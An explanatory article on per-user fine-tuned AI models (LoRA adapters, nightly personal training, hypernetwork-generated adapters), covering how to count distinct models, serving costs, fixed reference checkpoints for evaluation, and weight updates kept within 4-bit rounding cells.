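# Evaluating and documenting AI models that each user has individually updated

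## How one released model becomes a different model for each user

An individually updated AI model is one whose internal numbers have changed because of what a single person did with it. Providers, the organisations that release models, usually test one model and publish a report that covers every user, because everyone runs that same model. If each user's copy keeps learning after release, the report describes the original model, which few users, or perhaps none, still have. It is an open question what testing and documentation can establish in that situation.

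A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, predicts what comes next in a text by multiplying and adding a very large set of stored numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs text through it, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many times. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, more specific dataset, starting from weights that already work. A checkpoint is an exact copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

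Providers normally train a model, freeze it (stop changing its weights), test it and release it. The tests include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models, and capability tests, which check whether a model can do a particular thing, especially something dangerous. The provider then writes a model card, which describes the model, how it was tested, and its intended uses and limits. Throughout this process, providers assume that the checkpoint they test is the same as the one in use. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper, *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, that this assumption is already becoming less reliable.

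### A small addition to a frozen model

Giving every user a full copy of a large model would take far too much storage. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and one checkpoint takes up about 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fine-tuned copies would fill 35 terabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less storage and that most work on personal models now relies on.

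A model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. At a given layer it turns a list of numbers x into another list h by multiplying x with a matrix W₀:

h = W₀x

LoRA leaves W₀ exactly as it was and adds a second term:

h = W₀x + BAx

The matrix in effect is therefore W = W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small, often 4, 8 or 16. A maps the k numbers of x to r numbers, and B maps those r numbers to d numbers. Training changes only A and B and leaves W₀ fixed. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and every adapted model starts out identical to the base model, which is the model as its provider released it. The adapter consists of the A's and B's for all the matrices that the engineer chooses to adapt. A user's model is the base model together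 with all the weight changes for that person.

An adapter saves space because it holds far fewer numbers than the matrix it adapts. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. An adapter of rank r for a matrix with n_in columns and n_out rows holds r(n_in + n_out) numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this formula with the same dimensions. At rank 8, the adapter adds 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the number in the original matrix. The share can be smaller for a whole model, since engineers often adapt only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4 and reduced the file for one adapted model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models then need about 354 gigabytes, including the 350-gigabyte base model they share.

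Although B and A together contain only 0.39% as many numbers as W₀, their product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, so adding it can change all 16.8 million entries in W₀, though not independently of one another. Hu and colleagues tested this method on GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, using a model with 1.5 billion weights. Training 4.7 million new numbers gave an average score of 91.3, compared with 91.1 from retraining the whole model. A small file can therefore adapt a model to a task about as well as full retraining, at least on tasks like these.

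Engineers can keep the adapter separate and add its contribution as the model runs, or they can compute W₀ + BA once and store the merged weights, which makes the user's model exactly as fast as the base model. Anyone who has kept A and B can undo the merge by subtracting BA to recover W₀. But a server that has merged one adapter can't easily process requests for other adapters in the same batch. A provider with many users therefore has a commercial reason to keep adapters separate, which also makes it easiest to identify what changed.

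### From a person's history to a person's weights

LoRA doesn't specify whose data an adapter is trained on. Hu and colleagues trained adapters for tasks. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced One PEFT Per User (OPPU), which trains an adapter for each user. PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA. Later papers on personal adapters mostly compare their methods with OPPU.

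The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Meta's open model, on other people's data so that it could do the tasks. They merged that training into the model's weights and froze them. Then, for each of 100 test users per task, they trained a separate adapter on that user's record, which might hold papers, film tags, product ratings or tweets. If the record did not come as questions and answers, they trained the adapter to predict the next piece of text in it.

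The gains from personal adapters varied by task. On tagging films the way a given user would, accuracy rose from 47.8% for the shared model to 60.0% with a personal adapter. On writing news headlines in an author's style, the score for word overlap with the real headline rose only from 0.186 to 0.191. Searching the user's history for four relevant items and adding them to the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, reached 62.2% accuracy on the film task. Combining this search with the adapter reached 64.5%.

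The adapter did better than the search method when Tan and colleagues cut each history down to its 100 least relevant items. In guessing which paper an author would cite, the search method's accuracy dropped to 62.6%, below the shared model's 65.9%, while the adapter's stayed at 68.3%. All of these results come from the users with the longest histories, which averaged between about 56 and 960 items depending on the task, so they apply more to heavy users than to occasional ones.

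OPPU needs a training run for every person, and another whenever that person's habits change. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Profile-to-PEFT, which replaces the training run with a single calculation. The base model writes a summary of the user's history, and a search adds the past items most relevant to the current request. A separate model converts this profile into a list of numbers. A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network, takes that list and a label for each position in the base model and produces A and B for all the positions in one pass. The researchers trained the hypernetwork on many users at once to produce adapters that lower the error in predicting what those users did next. After training, it can produce an adapter for someone who was not in that group.

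At deployment, this method is 33 times faster than OPPU. Its average accuracy on the classification tasks is also slightly higher, at 58.0% against 56.8%. But training on each person's own data, as OPPU does, still gives better results on some tasks. OPPU was clearly better at sorting news articles (78.1% against 71.6%), and it also did better on product ratings and on writing abstracts.

The search step in Profile-to-PEFT makes the resulting model harder to test. It adds history relevant to the current request to the user's profile, so the adapter can differ between requests and a user has no single set of personal weights to examine. The update rule, the procedure that turns a user's data into changed weights, stays fixed. In Profile-to-PEFT, it consists of the hypernetwork and the code that assembles the profile.

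### Training overnight on the day's conversations

Both of those methods start from an existing record, but an assistant in daily use builds its record as it goes, and its users keep having to repeat themselves. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software developer who tells the assistant week after week how to name functions. In the paper's design, the assistant works normally by day and keeps new facts in its context window, the text the model can take into account at once. Overnight, a three-stage process moves those facts into an adapter, and the next day starts with an empty context window.

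The first stage is reflection. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, reads the transcripts three times and lists what is worth keeping: the user's preferences, corrections of the assistant's mistakes, and facts about the project. In the synthesis stage, the same model writes 20 short invented conversations for each item, in which a user asks about it and an assistant responds correctly. The last stage trains a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, only on these conversations, not on the user's own transcripts. Each test case produced around 18,000 training conversations.

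To test the design, Dennis and colleagues generated ten long software-development conversations and continued each one three times, each time adding about as much new work as the original contained. They compared the design with compaction, which coding assistants use when the context window fills up. The assistant summarises the earlier conversation, here to a sixth of its length, and continues from the summary. The researchers then asked the model 1,146 questions about the original conversations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

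| What the model had to go on | Preferences | Corrections | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Summary after three rounds of compaction | 62.0 | 36.3 | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Adapter only, empty context | 94.3 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| Full original conversation in context | 91.1 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

The training took about an hour and a half per conversation on a data-centre GPU and 8.2 hours on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Dennis and colleagues estimate that the whole process costs around $5 per user per night on rented hardware.

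That is a large effect, and it makes per-user training look practical. It is less clear that storing facts in the model's weights works better than storing them as notes. The reflection stage already produces a list of facts, so the obvious alternative is to keep that list in a searchable store. The experiment did not test this. It compared the adapter with repeated summaries, which are a weak form of memory. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the conversations, extracted the facts, and wrote the training text and the questions, then graded the answers, so some of the 80.4% may reflect one model's agreement with itself.

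"Nightly" also slightly overstates what the researchers did. At each cycle they trained a new adapter on all the data so far, so they did not observe one adapter through weeks of successive updates. They also did not measure whether the training affected the model's general skills or its refusals of harmful requests, so they recommend auditing each adapter.

The usual automatic signal for when to stop training is the average prediction error on text outside the training data. This error was lowest after three passes through the data, but the graded answers kept improving until the eighth. An unattended process that used this error to choose a checkpoint would have kept a worse one every night.

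One of the paper's worked examples is also wrong. The reflection stage extracted the lesson that the function hmac.new() does not exist in Python's standard library, and the synthesis stage wrote conversations to teach a replacement. The function does exist. The same false claim appears among the examples of test material, so a model could earn credit for having learned it. Dennis and colleagues warn in general terms that errors in the day's conversations can end up in the weights, and this happened in their own demonstration. No test of the base model would have revealed the error.

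### Conversation, notes, weights

An adapter and an ordinary memory feature can look alike to the user, since with either one the assistant remembers something later. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of learning after release by where the change is stored. At the first level, information builds up during a conversation and is lost when it ends. The second level adds an external store that the system can write to and consult in later sessions, which includes chat memory, saved skills for agents and document search. At the third level, the weights themselves change, and the change persists. A system can combine all three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, suggests locating an improvement by clearing the context, removing the records or restoring the old weights, and seeing which of these makes it disappear.

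A system can improve considerably without any training by storing information. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that get better at simulated banking tasks by writing to a shared memory, guided by signals that a business already collects, such as whether a customer accepted a solution. The paper argues against updating weights partly because of the expense, which includes new evaluation and safety work for every update.

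We focus on the third level because it changes the weights that the provider tested. Notes can also change behaviour a great deal, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to follow how systems develop at all three levels. But with notes, every user still runs the tested checkpoint, so an auditor can read the notes, delete them, and rerun the provider's tests on the weights in use. Once the weights have changed, the provider's tests describe different weights from the ones producing the answers, and nobody can tell what the user taught the model by reading A and B.

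Some systems are hard to assign to a level. Profile-to-PEFT stores a written profile and computes weights from it, so deleting the profile undoes the change, much as deleting a note would. It still belongs to the third level because it answers the user's question with weights that the provider didn't test.

### What is in use in December 2026

Models with separate weights for each user are much more common in papers than in products. Dennis and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the major platforms never update weights for individual users, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe weight changes after release as still under research. The leading products store notes about users instead. According to Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, ChatGPT stores details about its users, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, keeps notes on their preferences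 and feedback. As of December 2026, probably no leading laboratory trains separate weights for each user in a public product, though Dennis and colleagues' statement from May is already old for this field.

Companies can readily buy fine-tuning as a service. Tinker, from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines, lets a customer choose an open model and supply data and a training script. The service then builds and trains a LoRA adapter, as *Fine-Tuning Simplified* explains. Thinking Machines' own first model, Inkling, became available for fine-tuning on Tinker in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). River AI, whose founder Igor Babuschkin also co-founded xAI, sells a similar service and raised $1.1 billion within about four months of its incorporation, according to The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep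 their own models*.

These services already produce many different models from one base model. But the customer is typically a company, whose whole staff may share one adapter. A customer who trains an adapter, stops, and then deploys it also repeats the provider's old sequence of training first and deploying afterward, on a smaller scale. River AI's fine-tuning service is already a product, while its personal AI that keeps improving is still a plan, which Verdict lists among the things the new funding will support.

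Engram, a start-up, comes closer to models that never stop training. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, describe adapters that keep learning from a team's documents, conversations and feedback, with Notion, Microsoft and Harvey as partners. Asked why the adapters learn from teams rather than individuals, Biderman said that either would work but teams have more material to learn from. The method needs direct access to the weights, so it is easiest to apply to open models. Biderman also thinks that all the leading laboratories are working on memory and continual learning, but more as a product feature than as a research priority. He is a competitor, though his view fits with what those laboratories sell.

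A few companies advertise a separate model for each person. Personal AI's *Welcome to MODEL-1* offers "an AI model that's uniquely yours, not a general, shared model", and according to the 2024 app-store listing for Human AI Labs' *Personal AI*, the messages users send train their own model. Neither piece of marketing copy gives a measure of how much any user's weights change. First Person Labs, the start-up in Hornstein's article, has announced that it wants to make AI more personal than memory features do, but that alone doesn't show whether it updates any weights. *Guardian Angel*, an essay that first appeared in December 2025, goes furthest. It proposes a personal model whose weights update in real time as its owner works, and suggests that a start-up should build it.

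Training on a user's own device falls between the two. It is feasible for a model with seven billion weights, since updating one took 8.2 hours on a consumer graphics card, and Biderman expects personal computers and phones to become targets "one day". Dennis and colleagues recommend it for privacy, because what the model learns stays on the user's own hardware. However, the provider would never receive the adapter, so it could not test the user's model.

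## How many distinct models there are

A test result applies to the model the tester ran and to any other model that counts as the same one. When providers released one checkpoint to everyone, hardly anyone needed to define "the same". If each user has their own adapter, the definition matters, because four reasonable definitions give model counts that differ by factors of millions.

The strictest definition of "the same model" requires identical weights, which a computer can check by comparing two files. Another requires identical behaviour on every possible input. Because language models usually pick each word partly at random, this means that each possible output must be equally likely from both models. A third definition counts all models made from one base model as the same model. The loosest counts all models with the same product name as one, as most users do.

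In existing products, the same model name can already refer to different weights at different times. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o had three dated versions, and that the default could change with each release. Researchers who want repeatable results therefore avoid names that always point to the newest version. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a study of cultural values in models' answers, gives exact version names and says that anyone who repeats its 840 requests will get identical outputs. That is too optimistic, because hardware and software versions can also affect the output, and one of the three names, gemini-2.5-flash, doesn't include a date.

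Suppose a provider has a million users, trains each user's adapter every night, and replaces the base model once during the year without renaming the product.

| Definition of "the same model" | Models in use on one night | Models over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | 1,000,000 | 365,000,000 |
| Identical behaviour on every input | unknown, at most 1,000,000 | unknown, at most 365,000,000 |
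| Common descent | 1 | 2 |
| Same product name | 1 | 1 |

The 365 million figure is a million users times 365 nightly updates. It is an upper bound, since a user who doesn't use the system that day gives it nothing to train on. Many nightly updates may make no noticeable difference, but proving this would require comparing the models on every input, so nobody can fill in the behaviour row.

Keeping all these checkpoints is feasible. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) surveyed 7,051 public adapters and found that the median file for a base model with eight billion weights takes up about 168 megabytes. A million such files, one night's worth, would take up 168 terabytes, and a year's worth about 61 petabytes. Full copies of the same model, at two bytes per weight, would take up 16 petabytes for one night and 5,840 for the year. Training costs more than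 storage. At the $5 per user per night that Dennis and colleagues estimated, this provider would spend about $1.8 billion a year on training.

### Where the definitions disagree

Two people may use the same frozen checkpoint while the assistant keeps different notes about each of them. The weights are identical, and so is the behaviour if the notes count as part of the input, because either copy would answer the same way given the same notes and question. Yet the two people get different answers in daily use, so it seems best to say that they share a model but use different systems. Providers can also create different systems from one model. *Forty Questions* (2026) notes that a default system prompt (instructions that the provider places before the user's text) or a different reasoning setting can change the answers without changing the weights.

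Adapters create the opposite problem, since different files can produce the same model. Double every number in B and halve every number in A, and the product BA stays the same. More generally, for any invertible r × r matrix M,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

so there are infinitely many pairs of files that give the same outputs, apart from rounding. A comparison of weights should therefore look at W₀ + BA and ignore how the adapter splits the change between A and B.

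More often, two adapters do differ, and it is hard to tell whether the difference matters. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical problem. An auditor samples answers from a trusted reference and from the model in question, then tests whether the two distributions are the same. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check, in which both models use the same random seed. This makes generation nearly deterministic, so far fewer outputs are consistent with the reference.

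Either kind of test can show that two models differ, but not that they agree on every prompt. Suppose two adapters behave identically except on one prompt in 10,000. An auditor who tries 1,000 random prompts will miss the difference with probability (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A short test can still identify models that differ a lot. *Forty Questions* picks out the right model from 94 candidates 92.5% of the time, using forty one-word answers. Asking for a colour or a fruit would probably work much less well on two adapters that share a base model and differ only in what they know about their users' work.

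Merging an adapter into the base produces a different file that performs the same calculation. Someone comparing files would therefore count two models, but someone comparing outputs would count one, unless a rounding error changes the choice between two almost equally likely words. The way a server loads an adapter can matter too. *MinT* (Mind Lab, 2026) describes a system for training and serving large numbers of adapters. Before crediting a score to an adapter, the system's developers compare the adapter running alone with the same adapter running on a shared base.

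Some servers make changes much larger than rounding errors. *LoRazor* (2026) saves computation by switching the adapter off for part of a request, so the base model alone produces some of the answer. Kliukovkin classifies 25 of 62 serving systems as approximate, meaning that their outputs can differ from those of the same adapters served normally. So an auditor with a user's exact checkpoint may still not have the model that answered the user.

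*COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines shared and personal learning in a way that none of the four definitions handles well. Each user has ten learned vectors, which the system places in front of the question as if they were words. These vectors contain about 20,000 numbers per user, equal to 0.0012% of the model's 1.7 billion weights. After each round of conversations, the system updates both the vectors and the weights that all users share. The experiment had 256 simulated users and 51 updates. Counting only the shared weights, there was one model at a time and 52 in total, including the original. If each user's vectors also count, there were 256 at a time and 13,312 in total.

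The vectors should probably count, because training sets them and nobody can read them, which makes them more like an adapter than a note. But even the larger count doesn't show that one user's ratings change the model that the other 255 people use. Resetting that user's vectors would not undo those changes. The shared weights also matter for performance. When users gave feedback half the time, a written profile of each user scored 3.65 out of 10 with no training and 4.47 when the shared weights were trained. COPE, which uses learned vectors instead of the written profile, scored 4.69.

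Counting distinct sets of weights is almost meaningless when a system keeps generating new adapters. With Profile-to-PEFT, the method from Tan and colleagues, someone who asks thirty questions in a day could use thirty models, each for a few seconds, or one per login if the system generates the adapter at login instead. It is more useful to count versions of the hypernetwork and save the profiles given to it, because a version and a profile together can reproduce an adapter.

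An adapter can be regenerated only while the hypernetwork that produced it exists. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes a system that generates an adapter on the user's device once, or infrequently, and attaches it for each query. The device can then delete the components that generated the adapter. After that, the adapter file may be the only record of what the user's model was.

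### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Reproducing a result requires identical weights and details of how the model was run and scored. For each score, *MinT* records the exact adapter version, the compatible base model, which matrices the adapter changes, how the software formats the prompt, the scoring method and the serving path. These details are a sensible minimum, because a product name or a label such as "an adapter for Qwen3-4B" doesn't identify the exact model.

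For estimating risk, two models should count as the same if they behave alike on the inputs that bear on that risk. Nobody can test every input. Identical weights are too strict a requirement, since an adapter that has learned how a developer likes to name functions is a new set of weights but probably poses no new danger. Sharing a base model isn't enough either, because two models with the same base can behave differently. Models that behave alike now may learn different things later, so an estimate that has to hold for a month also depends on the update rule and the data that each user is likely to supply.

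Descent is the right starting point for assigning responsibility, as long as there is a record of who released the base model, who ran each update and whose data went in. Behaviour isn't enough, because two companies could train adapters that nobody can tell apart, and only one of them might have trained the adapter that caused harm. Users can learn from the product name where to complain, but not who was at fault. Whether the law treats an updated model as a new one is a separate question.

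### How many, how often, how large

In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, first given in 2025, Stephanie Chan asks three questions about a future in which models keep learning after release: how many models there will be, how often they will update, and how large the updates will be. She argues that the answers affect how serious the problems are and which solutions are possible. She offers two scenarios and asks the audience whether they seem realistic. In one, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. In the other, half of all adults worldwide have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

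The company scenario has only 500 live models, but at one checkpoint per model per minute, they would produce about 263 million checkpoints a year. That is not far below the 365 million from a million people whose models update nightly. The personal scenario means roughly three billion live models, since the world has about six billion adults. Chan gives no update interval for this scenario, but nightly updates would produce about 1.1 trillion checkpoints a year.

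By the time a one-hour test of a company's model finished, the model would have been updated sixty times. The same test of a personal assistant could finish before the next nightly update, but an evaluator would have to run it three billion times, once for each assistant.

Neither total measures how much the updates change the models. A million models that differ only in tone may need less testing than ten that have learned different jobs. Adapter file size is a poor guide to the amount of change, because even a small adapter can alter every entry in a weight matrix.

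### What it costs to serve a private model

The number of private models will depend partly on how much they cost to run. Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 sequences at once. Running a private set of full weights for a single user might be at least 100 times less compute-efficient.

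To generate the next token (a word or part of a word), a GPU has to read weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. The reading is slow. If many users share the weights, the GPU can read them once and do the arithmetic for everyone in the batch. In Patel's interview with Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, Pope works out the efficient batch size by setting the two times equal:

N_total / memory bandwidth = B × N_active / computing speed

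B is the number of sequences in the batch, N_total is the number of weights in the model, and N_active is the number that the model uses for one token. The two can differ because DeepSeek-V3 consists partly of many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Rearranging gives

B = (computing speed / memory bandwidth) × (N_total / N_active)

The first factor is about 300 on most GPUs, once the units match. The second is about 18 for DeepSeek, which activates 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The efficient batch is therefore about 5,400. Pope gets 2,400 by using 8 for the second factor, on the assumption that DeepSeek activates 32 of its 256 experts, but the report puts the number at 8 of 256. Patel's estimate still holds because Patel said "more than", but the threshold is over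 twice as high.

The same reasoning gives the extra GPU time needed to serve a lone user. With a single sequence, the GPU needs to read only the active weights, but it does so for one token instead of thousands. Reading them takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so each token uses about 300 times the ideal GPU time. This estimate leaves out the memory that the conversation takes up, and real servers never reach the ideal.

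Measurements give a similar range. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the throughput of DeepSeek-V3 on eight H200 GPUs as 163 tokens per second with two requests at a time, or about 20 per GPU, and 2,751 with 128. DeepSeek's own service averages 1,850 per GPU while generating text, about 90 times the two-request rate, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The comparison is rough because the hardware and workloads differ. Throughput would be lower still with only one request at a time, so a penalty of 100 looks about right, or a little low.

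Patel concludes that these costs favour large organisations. Unlike an individual, a company whose staff and software agents send thousands of requests at once can fill a batch for its own private weights. On these numbers, Chan's 500 companies could each afford a full private model, but three billion people could not, at least in data centres. The costs are different for someone who runs a small model on a personal computer, because the machine is already paid for and has no other users to share a batch with.

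The penalty applies to private copies of all the weights. Adapters avoid most of it, because the server can compute W₀x for everyone in one batch and then add each user's own BAx. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a server that works this way, keeping all the adapters in main memory and copying to the GPU only those the current batch uses. On one A100 GPU, with a base model of seven billion weights and rank-8 adapters, it processed 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, a loss of about 5%. Serving a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter achieved 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory at 100. Merging was faster only when there was a single adapter.

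That result may not hold for personal adapters. The loss stayed small because the number of adapters in any one batch stopped growing, and in the simulated traffic some adapters were much more popular than others. Real traffic also seems to be skewed. Kliukovkin cites a service with more than a thousand adapters, where the top five receive over 70% of requests. But a personal adapter has only one user, so almost every request in a batch might need a different adapter. *LoRazor* found that when traffic is spread evenly across adapters, the throughput of vLLM, a widely used server, falls as the number of different adapters rises.

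Nobody has published a test with anything like a million active users. In Kliukovkin's survey, the median system used 20 adapters in its main experiment, and only ten had a reported run with 1,000 or more. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes production services with hundreds of adapters on one base model. *MinT* comes closest, with a catalogue of a million adapter versions, but one server kept only hundreds in its cache and ran at most 64 different ones in a batch.

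A user whose adapter isn't in the cache has to wait briefly for it to load. With a four-billion-weight model, *MinT* took 4.1 seconds to return a first response using a newly loaded adapter. With a merged copy, the server needed 72 seconds to prepare the file and another 56 to respond. For a provider with a million occasional users, keeping one base model running and swapping the adapters is cheaper. The provider has a strong reason not to replace the base model often, because an adapter fits only the base it was trained for. Retraining a million adapters once, at $5 each, would cost $5 million.

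## What a fixed reference model means

A reference model is a fixed checkpoint with up to three uses. Test reports describe it, anyone can measure how far a user's model has changed from it, and people can return to it when an update goes wrong. A base model that the provider leaves unchanged can serve as a reference model even if no user runs it as released.

When everyone uses the same frozen model, one file does all three jobs, so nobody has to tell them apart. But a service might have 10,000 customers, each with an adapter that has changed since launch. Suppose the launch report gives the base model's score on a medical exam as 70%, but one customer's model now scores 64% and another's scores 73%. The report no longer describes the models customers use. Because both models started from the base model, the provider can still report that one has lost six points and the other has gained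 three. If the first customer complains, the provider can switch off the adapter, which returns that customer to the base model from the next request.

Researchers who study fine-tuning already use base models to measure how much a model has changed and as a point to return to. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a method for choosing training data, lets an engineer limit how far a model's other abilities may move while it learns a new one. In one experiment, the model learns to answer medical questions, and the paper reports the change from the base model on that task and on tests of social bias, truthfulness and general knowledge. *SafeTune* (2026) is a software library for repairing safety problems that fine-tuning causes. One of its tools patches the fine-tuned checkpoint in seconds. Another can't edit a finished checkpoint, so it repeats the fine-tuning from the base model with a defence switched on,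 which requires the base weights and the training data.

Switching off an adapter is easier than either repair, but the customer loses everything the model learned through it. It also leaves in place any notes the service keeps outside the weights.

### Which checkpoint to measure from

The reference doesn't have to be the release. It could also be the last state that somebody approved, or simply last week's checkpoint.

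The released model has the fullest test report and never changes. But after a year, nearly every user's model will differ from it, mostly because of changes the user wanted, so an alarm that goes off at a set distance from the release may eventually go off for everyone. Last week's checkpoint is better for finding which update broke something, and it is usually better to restore because the user loses only a week of learning.

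An approved state is a compromise, since someone has tested it and it can be fairly recent. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI includes a rule of this kind. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can skip outside evaluation of a model if it uses benchmark scores and features such as architecture to show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The rule would be less reliable if a model that skipped evaluation could become the reference for the next one, because after several such steps a model might be very different from any that an outsider had tested.

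The same problem affects any limit that applies to one update at a time. Write M₀ for the release, Mₙ for the model after n updates, and d for some measure of the distance between two models, such as the difference in their scores on a test. If every update stays within a limit ε of the state before it, all that follows is

d(M₀, Mₙ) ≤ nε

With a limit of 0.2 points a night, a model could lose 73 points in a year without breaking the rule if every change were a loss. If each night's change were equally likely to be up or down, most of the changes would cancel, and the model's score would typically end the year about 0.2 × √365, or 3.8 points, from where it started. A personal model probably falls between these two cases, since one person tends to supply similar data night after night. An ordinary test can't measure nightly changes this small, because the standard error of a score on 600 questions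 is about 2 points, ten times the nightly limit.

In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught language models new facts in batches and occasionally rounded the updated weights to produce a new release file. Five times, across three runs, they scored the model on four standard tests before and after this rounding. The average score changed by −0.75, −0.79, −0.04, −1.54 and −0.87 points. Any one of these changes could be noise, but all five are negative, and they average −0.80 points with a standard error of 0.24.

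One of the four tests was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a short description. In a run with an eight-billion-weight model, the score was 67.7 at release, 59.5 after the first batch of facts, 55.8 after the fourth and 54.0 after the sixth. A rule that allowed a loss of up to four points since the previous check would have flagged the first drop but allowed the next two, which took off another 5.5 points in total.

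A provider needs at least two reference models. It needs the previous state to diagnose a bad update, and a fixed checkpoint to limit total change. If a user's model goes past that limit for good reasons, someone can test it and approve it as a new reference, but the record should still give its distance from the released model.

### Updating a model inside its rounding error

Most ways of updating weights produce a different file from the one the provider tested. Liu and colleagues found a way to change the weights a model runs on so that the released file can still be recovered from them exactly. Their method depends on how providers compress models.

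A 4-bit release stores each weight as one of 16 codes. Each block of weights, often 64, shares a number called a scale, and a weight's code and scale together give its value. Suppose the values a weight can take in one block include 0.010, 0.020 and 0.030, with none in between. Any original weight between 0.015 and 0.025 becomes 0.020, so the file doesn't record whether it was 0.0172 or 0.0227. Liu and colleagues call this interval a cell. They leave 1% of its width unused at each end, so the usable part runs from 0.0151 to 0.0249. The distance from the stored value to the nearer edge of the usable part, which they call the room and write as M, is 0.0049.

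Training then changes the weight only within that room:

w′ = w + M tanh(s(BA))

Here w is the stored value and w′ is the value the model runs on. A and B are small trainable matrices like those in LoRA, and s is a fixed number, usually 40. The function tanh, applied to each entry of the matrix, turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so w′ can never be further than M from w. If s(BA) is 0.5 for our weight, tanh gives 0.46 and w′ is 0.0223. If training raises s(BA) to 100, w′ is 0.0249. Both values still round to 0.020, which has the same code as before.

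The rounding has to use the original scales. A program that compresses a model normally sets each block's scale from the largest weight in the block, so a small change to that weight could change the scale and give other weights in the block new codes.

The update is a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes for models with 27 to 31 billion weights. The provider can withdraw it by subtracting M tanh(s(BA)) from the weights in use, or by no longer adding it, which restores the released model.

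After every update, Liu and colleagues checked the codes of all the weights they could change. In two long runs, one weight out of 1.4 billion ended up outside its cell. An early attempt with the eight-billion-weight model produced tens of thousands of wrong codes because the 16-bit format that held the updated weights was too coarse for the narrowest cells. Freezing 272,192 of 6.9 billion weights fixed this.

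The rounding error leaves a lot of room for new facts. Liu and colleagues trained 4-bit models from several developers on 291 real facts, then asked them 507 questions about those facts. The updated models answered between 83% and 99% correctly. Six of the models had answered the same questions before training, and none got more than 1.7% right.

They also tested a longer sequence of six batches of 500 facts on the eight-billion-weight model. From the second batch on, half of the training material came from earlier batches, to limit forgetting. Each update used up some of the remaining room, so after every second batch they restored it by rounding the updated weights to a new 4-bit file. They ran the sequence twice.

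| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Facts learned from the first batch when it was new | 76.1% | 81.8% |
| Facts learned from the sixth batch when it was new | 37.6% | 44.7% |
| Lowest final recall for an earlier batch, relative to what the model first learned from it | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| Codes changed by the two roundings to a new file | 33.4% and 34.6% | 34.0% and 34.6% |

The model kept what it had learned, but its ability to learn new facts fell by about half. The shrinking room for new learning explains only part of this drop. In a related experiment on a smaller model, where the room never shrank, learning still fell from 54.6% to 27.1% over six batches. General ability also fell in the first run, where the final HellaSwag score was 13.7 points below the released model's and scores on the other three tests were 3.0 to 4.7 points lower.

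The last row of the table limits the guarantee. Each rounding to a new file changed about a third of the codes, so rounding the weights recovered the vendor's original file only through the first two batches. After that, it produces the newest file, and anyone who wants the original needs a saved copy. The average scale also grew by 33.4% over a run with nine such roundings. It rose by 4.3% at the first and 2.4% at the ninth, and had not settled by the end.

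Keeping every weight inside its cell doesn't keep a model's behaviour close to the released model's. When Liu and colleagues repeated the six batches without the limit, the HellaSwag score fell by 14.5 points, only slightly more than the 13.7 points it fell with the limit. In another experiment, they trained a LoRA adapter too aggressively and then forced every weight back into its cell. The released file could still be fully recovered, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen from 9.33 to 3.2 million, so it could no longer produce language.

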